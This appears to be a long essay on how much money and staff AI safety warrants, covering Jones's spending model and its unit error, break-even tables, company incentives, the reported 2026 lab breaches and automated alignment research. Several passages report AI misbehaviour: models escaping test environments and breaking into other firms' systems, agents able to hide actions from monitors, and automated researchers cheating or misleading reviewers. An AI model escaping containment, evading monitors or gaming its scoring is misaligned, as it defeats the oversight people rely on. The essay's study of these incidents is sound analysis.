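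If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment would protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, and if the danger were ten or twenty years away, she could spread the cost over that time.

Estimates of what people would pay to avoid small risks may not scale up to a 1% risk. The surveys and wage studies typically deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk of that size may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk.

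### Jones's model

A Stanford economist, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, built a model to turn these values into a budget. One typical person stands for the whole country and divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. The danger arises only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

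u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and β reduces it slightly because it lies in the future.

Spending more is worthwhile until the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption. At that point:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

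The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x, and dividing both by u′(c) × c, gives the condition at the centre of the paper:

s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life

The share of income spent on safety is s, and the elasticity again measures how strongly the risk responds to spending. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consumed about $56,000 each in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

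Jones first tries figures that he considers low. With an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of 180, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the best share is about 1.8% of GDP. An elasticity of 0.01 looks very modest, since raising spending by 10% would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.999%.

The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve along which returns diminish:

risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

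δ₀ is the risk with no spending, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. Jones sets α, the effectiveness of spending, by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half, and a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Spending that much would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%, and no amount could bring it below 0.5%.

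The rest of the baseline is more conventional. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, gives no weight to future generations, and assumes that an extra dollar gives a quarter as much satisfaction to someone who consumes twice as much. With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones reported this figure in a January 2025 draft and kept it in the March revision, which also shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

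| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
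| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making spending more effective can either raise or lower the best budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the country can remove most of that risk with less money, so it should spend less than if effectiveness were more moderate. If the same spending would remove only 20%, the country should also spend less, because much of the money would be wasted.

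Jones then ran ten million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. For example, the risk could be anything from 0% to 2%, and spending could remove anything from none to all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. The zeros came from combining a low risk with ineffective spending. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the proportion of zeros fell to 12.8%.

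Jones chose the ranges, so these proportions are not measured probabilities. The average is not a recommended budget either, because a government has to choose one budget before it knows which simulation resembles the real world, and the best budget under that uncertainty can differ from the average of the budgets that are best in each simulation.

### Whether the yearly percentages are right

The yearly percentages appear too high, even on Jones's assumptions. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. American GDP is about $31 trillion a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would total about $49 trillion. That spending would remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $11 trillion.

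The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the model weighs that value against only one year of spending, when the spending lasts ten years. Jones calculates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to eliminate all the removable risk. Yet the paper's figure of 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, and that spending eliminates only two thirds of the removable risk.

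Dividing the value of life by ten puts both sides of the comparison in the same units. In the formula, this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so each of Jones's published results now applies to a risk ten times as high. The best share is then 8.3% for a risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. It is zero for the baseline risk of 1%, because Jones finds that nothing is worth spending when the risk is 0.1%. On a rough recalculation, more than four fifths of the simulations would also give zero.

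The correction weakens the rough case much less, changing its 1.8% to 0.18% a year. Jones treats consumption and GDP as the same thing, but the figure of 180 is based on consumption. Consumption is about $19 trillion a year, so 0.18% is about $34 billion.

The two versions now give opposite results for a 1% risk because they make different assumptions about the first dollars spent. Suppose the United States spends $1 billion a year on AI safety and increases that by 1%, or $100 million over ten years. With a constant elasticity of 0.01, the increase cuts the risk by one in a million, which is worth $3.4 billion. In the full model, the benefit is only about $38 million. Jones's curve has no cheap opportunities at the start, so if the first billion isn't worth spending, neither is any later one. That also explains why so few of his simulations gave a small positive budget.

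Research fields usually have some cheap opportunities, which makes the rough case more plausible at today's level of spending. But nobody has measured the elasticity, and Jones offers no data for either version. His argument that life is valuable enough to justify a large budget is sound only if spending can noticeably reduce the risk.

### How much the money has to achieve

The break-even method that Mueller and Stewart applied to homeland security does not need a curve. The table shows how much ten years of spending would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to be worth its cost. The calculation counts only American lives, valued at $10 million each, and does not discount the future.

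| Spending each year | Total over ten years | Cut in risk needed | Share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.03% |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | 0.003 points | 0.3% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.03 points | 3% |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 points | 9% |
| $4.9 trillion (15.8% of GDP) | $49 trillion | 1.4 points | More than all of it |

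A programme of $1 billion a year would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in one of every 340,000 possible futures. It is hard to be confident that a serious research programme would do less than that. A programme of $100 billion a year would need to remove 3% of the risk to break even, which is possible but much less obvious. Breaking even overall is also a weaker test than Jones's. If the first $10 billion removes 3% of the risk and the other $90 billion removes nothing, the whole programme breaks even although most of the money is wasted.

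In slides from August 2025, Jones also argued for a smaller sum, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. He was more cautious about the exact amount when he spoke to Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, but said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The table supports him as long as the spending reduces the risk even slightly.

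### What people paid to avoid Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones took the idea for his model from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans cut back on work, travel and shopping, which cost nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

But the 4% was a loss from a short emergency. At the same rate, people would pay about 13% of one year's GDP to deal with a 1% risk. Spread over ten years, that is 1.3% of GDP a year, or roughly $400 billion. This is far more than anyone spends on AI safety, but about a twelfth of the baseline result of 15.8%.

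Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was relatively short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to lose. In earlier work, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a Covid-19 death rate of 0.44%. The benchmark therefore shows only that a country can give up a lot when people are frightened. People could see Covid-19 killing their neighbours, while many doubt that AI will ever pose a comparable threat.

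In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) points out another difference. A family that stayed at home during the pandemic reduced its own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But preventing extinction is a global public good, as Bostrom argued, so Chevalier thinks asteroid defence is a better guide than the pandemic.

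Between 2015 and 2025 the United States spent, on a generous estimate, $3 billion on finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Chevalier guesses that such efforts halved the danger, and so reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected deaths prevented at a cost of roughly $750,000 each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million for the same ten-year horizon.

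If Americans valued protection from AI at $750,000 per life, the spending justified in the rough case would fall from $34 billion a year to about $2.6 billion. That is still more than twice the middle estimate of what the world spends on AI safety. But Chevalier doesn't claim the asteroid budget is correct. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be unable to judge such small probabilities. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, which suggests that indifference doesn't explain the low budget.

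Europe's programme costs about half as much per person as the American one, and the rest of the world contributes almost nothing. Chevalier expects this free-riding to be worse for AI, because if the United States slowed its development, other countries might speed up to take advantage. Jones sees the same problem among AI companies, each of which may reason that the others will race whatever it does, so it might as well race too.

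### Starting from a list of projects

Shulman and Thornley use the same values for life but start with things a government could buy. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's published estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. That gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years.

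Their list of remedies includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value that reduction cautiously:

1. If a catastrophe kills at least five of every nine people, a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
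2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 deaths on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, the highest official rate, leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. With the figures they consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), it is over 20 times the cost. This result doesn't depend on counting future generations, because about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people alive today.

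Like Jones's, this argument depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the listed projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They do not defend this reduction of 0.1 percentage points in detail. It would cut the total risk by about a twentieth, which seems reasonable for a programme on this scale, but it is still a judgment.

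Only a small part of their total is for AI. The items on their list add up to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, is for AI safety and governance. On the cautious figures, that $10 billion pays for itself if it provides just 1.5% of the total reduction in risk. Their argument therefore strongly supports spending about $1 billion a year of American public money on AI safety, but they don't use it to argue for hundreds of billions.

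Returns may also fall quickly, because each safeguard leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance and early detection could halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only another 0.25. Safeguards for AI that work at different stages would reduce each other's benefits in the same way.

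### A fixed share of research budgets

A simpler proposal does not use probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and co-authors have called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

A fixed share is easy to explain, and the amount it requires grows automatically as research on more capable systems grows. But the figure of a third is not based on any estimate of the risk or of what the money would achieve. Companies would still have to spend a third if they found a cheap and reliable way to align their models, and a third might be too little if the danger were much worse than expected.

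The amount also depends heavily on what counts as the research budget. A third of the staff at the four AI companies that Glass.ai studied would be about 3,700 people, ten times its count of their safety staff. At $1 million each, they would cost $3.7 billion a year. A third of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 would be over $240 billion, but most of their investment isn't research spending. Companies could relabel product work as safety, so the rule would need an agreed definition and an outside auditor.

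### The size of the gap

The table compares each result with the middle estimate of worldwide AI safety spending, $1 billion a year. The ranges in brackets use the high and low estimates.

| Basis | Yearly amount | Multiple of present spending |
|---|---|---|
| A third of Jones's simulations, and his baseline with matching units | Nothing | 0 |
| AI projects on Shulman and Thornley's list | Up to $1 billion | 1 (0.3 to 3) |
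| A third of staff at four AI companies | $3.7 billion | 4 (1 to 12) |
| Jones's rough case with matching units | $34 billion | 34 (11 to 110) |
| A third of 1% of American GDP | $100 billion | 100 (33 to 330) |
| 1% of American GDP | $310 billion | 310 (100 to 1,000) |
| Average of Jones's simulations | $2.5 trillion | 2,500 (840 to 8,400) |
| Jones's baseline as published | $4.9 trillion | 4,900 (1,600 to 16,000) |

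In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) took Jones's range as 1% to 8% of GDP and concluded that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much as the world does now. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.) The author put current spending at just over $100 million. If it is $1 billion instead, the range falls to about 300 to 1,500 times, before any correction for units.

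The two trillion-dollar figures are the least credible because they depend on the mismatch. The rough case is a better guide for anyone who accepts a 1% risk, but its result is proportional to the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the $34 billion becomes $3.4 billion. Present spending of $1 billion would be about right if the elasticity were 0.0003, which means that doubling the budget would cut the risk from 1% to only about 0.9998%. Someone who thinks the field has enough money must believe that the risk is far below 1%, that more money would barely reduce it, or some combination of the two.

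As with Lee's fund for a sudden shutdown of AI, a large total might not pay for many researchers. In Jones's model, "spending" is any sacrifice of consumption, and during the pandemic most of it was lost output. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, draws a parallel with AI in *I think we will be ok*. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and he doesn't expect that to happen because AI is too valuable.

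How much we would lose by slowing AI down depends on the benefits it would have brought. Jones's slides summarise an earlier model in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for that growth. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, since extra consumption adds little to their satisfaction. But if AI also halved the death rate from disease, even the cautious would accept about 25%, because delaying AI would also lead to deaths. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it avoids this trade-off, which is a reason to try it first.

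### Objections

Many people reject the probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes the chances of the various outcomes as highly uncertain, and *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an older profile from 80,000 Hours, reports expert estimates from 0.5% to well over 50%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. These are opinions about an event that has never happened. The researchers agree that the risk deserves attention, but that does not make their numbers accurate.

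The objection is much stronger against a large budget than a small one. Suppose the risk is only 0.01%, a hundredth of Jones's baseline. Removing it entirely would be worth $340 billion to Americans, so spending $1 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it removed 3% of the risk. Spending $100 billion a year over the same period would cost more than the benefit even if it removed all of the risk. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI safety deserves its present budget, or several times as much, and still reject Jones's percentages.

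Others complain that $10 million is far too much to pay for a life. Midtermist12, a commenter on the forum post, pointed out that the charities GiveWell recommends save lives for about $5,000 each, roughly 2,000 times less. This objection matters to a donor who could choose between the two. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. The same amount spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 40,000 to save as many of the world's eight billion people on average.

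That standard is about 85 times as strict as the American one, under which $1 billion is justified if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 3.4 million. The gap is smaller than the 2,000-fold difference in cost per life because a donor who counts lives in poor countries should also count the foreigners whom AI safety would protect. The charities also could not spend $100 billion a year and still save a life for every $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing governments, which already use the $10 million figure for road safety and pollution. That is a good answer for a finance ministry choosing between AI safety and safer roads, but it doesn't help a donor who could give the same money to a malaria charity.

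Justifying a total also doesn't show that present projects are worth funding, a problem readers raised with Lee's letter. Another commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noted that many people trying to reduce AI risk accuse each other of making it worse, and feared that $100 billion a year from a government would do more harm than spending nothing. If so, the elasticity is negative and no value of life, however high, can justify the money. This objection applies less to Shulman and Thornley because they start from named projects, but for AI they name only broad kinds of research and governance.

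## Judging whether more people and money would help

Even if the United States should spend $34 billion a year on AI safety, as Jones's rough case implies, the next $10 million from a donor could achieve nothing. It might pay for work a company was about to do anyway, or go to an organisation with nobody free to supervise new staff.

The answer also depends on who is deciding. A donor adds money to a field whose other funders may respond by giving less. A graduate who takes a research post adds the difference between her work and what the runner-up would have done in the post, plus whatever the runner-up does instead. A government has more options, because it can require every developer to pay for safeguards without hiring researchers itself.

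### What companies have reason to pay for

AI companies lose customers when their models are unreliable. A bank won't let a model handle payments if the model follows instructions hidden in an email. Some of these faults are also early forms of the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

Fixing mistakes in training tasks can make an AI model both more reliable as a product and less dangerous, as an experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Some tasks have mistakes that let the model collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks with such mistakes. In later simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while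 Anthropic's ordinary models did nothing as bad.

Recruitment can have a similar effect. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show Anthropic that they would fit in.

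Commercial incentives to prevent a catastrophe are much weaker, because a company bears only a small part of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million per life, the reduction in risk is worth $34 billion to Americans. Anthropic's shareholders can lose at most the value of their shares, about $1.5 trillion, so the reduction is worth only $15 million to them as investors. Society should buy the safeguard, but a company that cared only about its share price would not. Investors and staff also value their own lives, but those are a tiny fraction of the lives at stake.

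Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies can each delay a model at a cost of $4 billion in lost sales, and each delay reduces the danger by an amount worth $3 billion to each company. If both delay, each loses $4 billion in sales and gains $6 billion from the reduced danger. But whatever its rival does, a company that doesn't delay saves $4 billion and gives up only $3 billion, so neither delays. A law requiring both to delay would leave both better off.

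Anthropic reasoned this way in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the company feared that if it paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

### What they did after the breaches of 2026

Events that summer tested both arguments. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar breaches by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all during cybersecurity tests.

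OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools in its research clusters until it had secured each use. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches.

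In September another research model got limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and used AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, including previously unknown software flaws.

Anthropic began earlier, in April, before any of the breaches became public. It froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. After the breaches it also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. In November it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei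 called it substantial in a race where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

So companies will spend more on safety than the simple model of competition predicts, sometimes before anything has gone wrong in public. But several safeguards came late. OpenAI had not monitored all its tool-using models before July, and Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence in its outside tests. Google disclosed its May breaches only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

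It is also unclear how long the caution will last. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the company's August pause as a positive sign. The article also notes that several people who had led safety work there had recently left, and that market pressure would affect how long such efforts continued.

The companies now say that voluntary action is not enough. On 30 November, the heads of several leading developers called for some form of regulation or government action. This is what one would expect if companies were willing to slow down but afraid of doing so alone. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

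Companies will pay to contain and monitor their own models, so a donor's gift for that work will mostly replace their money. They have less reason to pay outsiders to look for flaws in that work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

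### Whether the field can use more people and money

At the rates projected for 2026, training programmes will produce roughly five to eleven fellows for every new post at the organisations on McAleese's list. Even if other employers hire some of these fellows, another fellowship place is unlikely to produce another full-time safety researcher.

Employers can have too many beginners to choose from and still offer starting pay of $1 million a year if they are short of experienced people. New researchers need someone to help them choose good problems and to catch wrong results. If one senior researcher can supervise five beginners, 500 beginners need 100 supervisors, which is a sixth of the technical staff in McAleese's count. Those supervisors would have less time for their own research.

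Funders also see a shortage of people who can build organisations. Asya Bergal, of Coefficient Giving, has argued that many people about to join established research groups would do more good by founding or joining organisations that recruit and train others. This may be right if those organisations produce supervisors and founders, but if they mainly produce beginners, they will add to the number of people waiting for positions.

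Lack of money still limits some work. The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups lobbying in Washington specifically on these risks, failed to get the funding it needed. Experienced staff can therefore end up without a budget even in a field with rich donors, though the funders may have had good reasons, and one rejected proposal doesn't prove a shortage of money.

Companies can expand their safety work much faster than non-profits can, because they can reassign people they already employ. In November, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, about as many as the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found there in the spring. Some of the employees in the November move are senior technical leaders. The company had already moved dozens of others, many of them from teams that make models more capable, and those transfers also took people away from work that may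 create the danger.

Transferring engineers doesn't make them alignment researchers, though, and Anthropic's earlier transfer, in April, was temporary. Most of the teams it reassigned had met their targets by early summer and could return to their old work.

Even at a rich company, skilled judgement can be the scarcest resource. In the spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its staff could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. During its April freeze, the company found problems in more than 10% of the sets of tasks it was using. Hiring more reviewers would help only if they were good at telling false alarms from real faults.

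A donor can pay for the chips that outside researchers need to run experiments on a small public model, but can't buy them access to an unreleased one. When OpenAI tightened its security in August, some of its own safety research couldn't continue until the company had moved it to new systems.

### AI agents as safety researchers

If experienced people are scarce, perhaps money can buy the work from AI instead. In April 2026, Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and what the stronger model could do if trained on correct answers. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap, far more than human researchers did, but also found ways to cheat.

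In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, obedience to hidden instructions, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time, for up to 48 hours.

1. Other agents surveyed the published research.
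2. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests, and the agents shared the result before trying again.

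The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model scored 60% before training and 90% afterwards, the method closed three quarters of the gap. They combined the tests by multiplying these shares and taking a root, so a method that brought no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

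According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the agents' best method also improved results on a test they had not seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven. But the researchers could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average or the best human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

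The agents were still far cheaper than the researchers, costing about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day, though the $960 excludes the chips used for training. At $250,000 a year, a researcher outside the companies costs about as much as seven agents running day and night.

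The agents did well at work that is unusually easy to score. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to research that lacks clear tests, and they didn't check whether the improvements survived extensive further training on other tasks. Their monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting the same method for another chance at a higher score, but some agents tried to mislead the reviewer.

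*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the remaining work may be much harder to buy. Somebody has to decide what a good test result implies about a model in the real world, and how much confidence several results justify together. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time, but if the same AI designed both tests and gave them the same blind spot, both could miss it 10% of the time. A company that wrongly assumed independence could then underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of ten.

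People make such mistakes too. After the summer's breaches, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to notice, partly because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people can see. If so, good reviewers become more valuable when AI agents are cheap.

Headcount is therefore becoming a worse measure of effort. Three people who run 500 agents count as three full-time equivalents, even if they try more methods in a week than a large department does in a year. Counting agent hours would overstate their contribution, since 150 attempts may yield one useful method. A better account would list people, computing power and research results separately. Headcount still helps measure work that depends on human judgement, such as deciding whether a system is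 safe enough to release or persuading a government to act.

### Neglected parts of a crowded field

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes judging neglectedness by the solution instead of the problem. The world spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and its effects, but very little of that goes to finding foods that people could grow without sunlight during a nuclear winter. Someone who looked only at the total might miss this work.

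The same could happen in AI safety if spending grew tenfold. Most of the money might go to companies' monitoring systems and to small faults that have good tests, where agents and engineers can make quick progress. Only a handful of people might still be checking those systems independently. AI control, which had nine papers in the conference data, could also remain small.

A small budget for a particular solution is weaker evidence that more money would help than a small budget for a whole problem. A commenter who worked in biotechnology described a start-up making medical tests from an unusual kind of molecule. Almost no other firms used that molecule, but the start-up still had a great many competitors, because customers don't care which molecule a test uses. Similarly, an unusual alignment method may have no other researchers because a common method works better.

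Donors can also easily misjudge which work receives little money. The essay gave protecting rainforests as an example of a neglected answer to climate change, but a reader replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. Another reader thought that an exceptional choice within a field helps, but seldom matters as much as choosing the right field. A donor should therefore ask people who already work on related problems why nobody is doing the job.

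### Political will or research

In 2026, some people who lobby governments argued that AI safety has plenty of ideas but too little political will. They point to measures that companies already know how to take. SaferAI, which rates how well companies manage risk, gave the best company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice that any of its competitors uses would score 59%.

Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, has roughly estimated how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45% if perhaps ten people in each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and about 19% if a strong international agreement slows development. He previously estimated 7% with such an agreement, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But if he is even roughly right, politicians could reduce the risk more than almost any single research project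 could.

The lobbyists also think the field has divided its staff badly. In 2025, Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy, estimated that American groups working on AI governance had about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, or about 3.6 people studying policy for each person trying to get it adopted. AI agents can write more reports, but they can't easily build the trust that persuades a minister, so the imbalance may grow.

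But attention alone has not produced laws. By December the heads of the leading companies were publicly asking for limits, and the breaches had been in the news for months. The lobbyists could reply that most politicians had still never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI, though they accept that one conversation does little. In a study of doorstep campaigning, a ten-minute talk shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

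Advocacy can also do harm, by turning safety into a partisan issue or leading to a bad law that is hard to repeal. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford fixed costs that small ones can't. Safety advocates answer that small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A law could favor large companies and still address this danger.

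The best reply to the lobbyists is that some laws depend on research that hasn't been done yet. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block a model if independent tests find an unacceptable risk. That power is useful only if the tests work, and Anthropic's own audits missed serious problems. The argument for political will is strongest for measures where it's already clear what to require, such as reporting incidents, securing model files and letting outside evaluators into companies. But nobody yet knows what the law should require as proof that a superhuman system is safe.

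### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety spending may speed up the development of dangerous systems. Customers will give more work to a model that follows instructions, and the extra revenue can pay for a more capable successor. thezvi makes a related complaint that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example requires it to build leading models, which encourages rivals to race harder as well as to copy its safeguards.

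Automated research has the same difficulty. The loop that Chen and colleagues built could probably improve a model's programming ability instead of its honesty if someone replaced the safety tests. Progress in capabilities is usually easier to measure, so agents may speed it up more than safety progress. A donor who pays for tools that help any AI researcher could then widen the gap between capabilities and safety.

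Other safety work slows development. Monitoring that needs a fifth more computing power leaves less for training, and the staff whom Anthropic moved from training to safety can't work on both. Independent audits and incident reports are unlikely to make models much more capable. So it makes sense to judge each project by its effect on both safety and capabilities, and to give less credit to one that mainly makes a product easier to sell.

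### A donor with $10 million

Suppose a donor with $10 million is choosing between AI safety and a malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000. The charity would save 2,000 lives with her money.

She thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next ten years, or 80 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. The field spends $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over ten years, so her $10 million gift raises its spending by 0.1%. If returns are logarithmic and doubling the field's spending would remove 5% of the risk, a 0.1% increase removes about 0.0072% of it. That saves about 5,800 lives on average, at roughly $1,700 each.

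If the field were ten times as large, the same gift would raise its spending by only 0.01% and save about 580 lives, at $17,000 each. The table shows how the result changes with her view of what doubling would achieve.

| Share of the risk removed by doubling the field's spending | Expected lives saved, field at $1 billion a year | Expected lives saved, field at $10 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
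| 1% | 1,150 | 115 |
| 5% | 5,800 | 580 |
| 20% | 23,000 | 2,300 |

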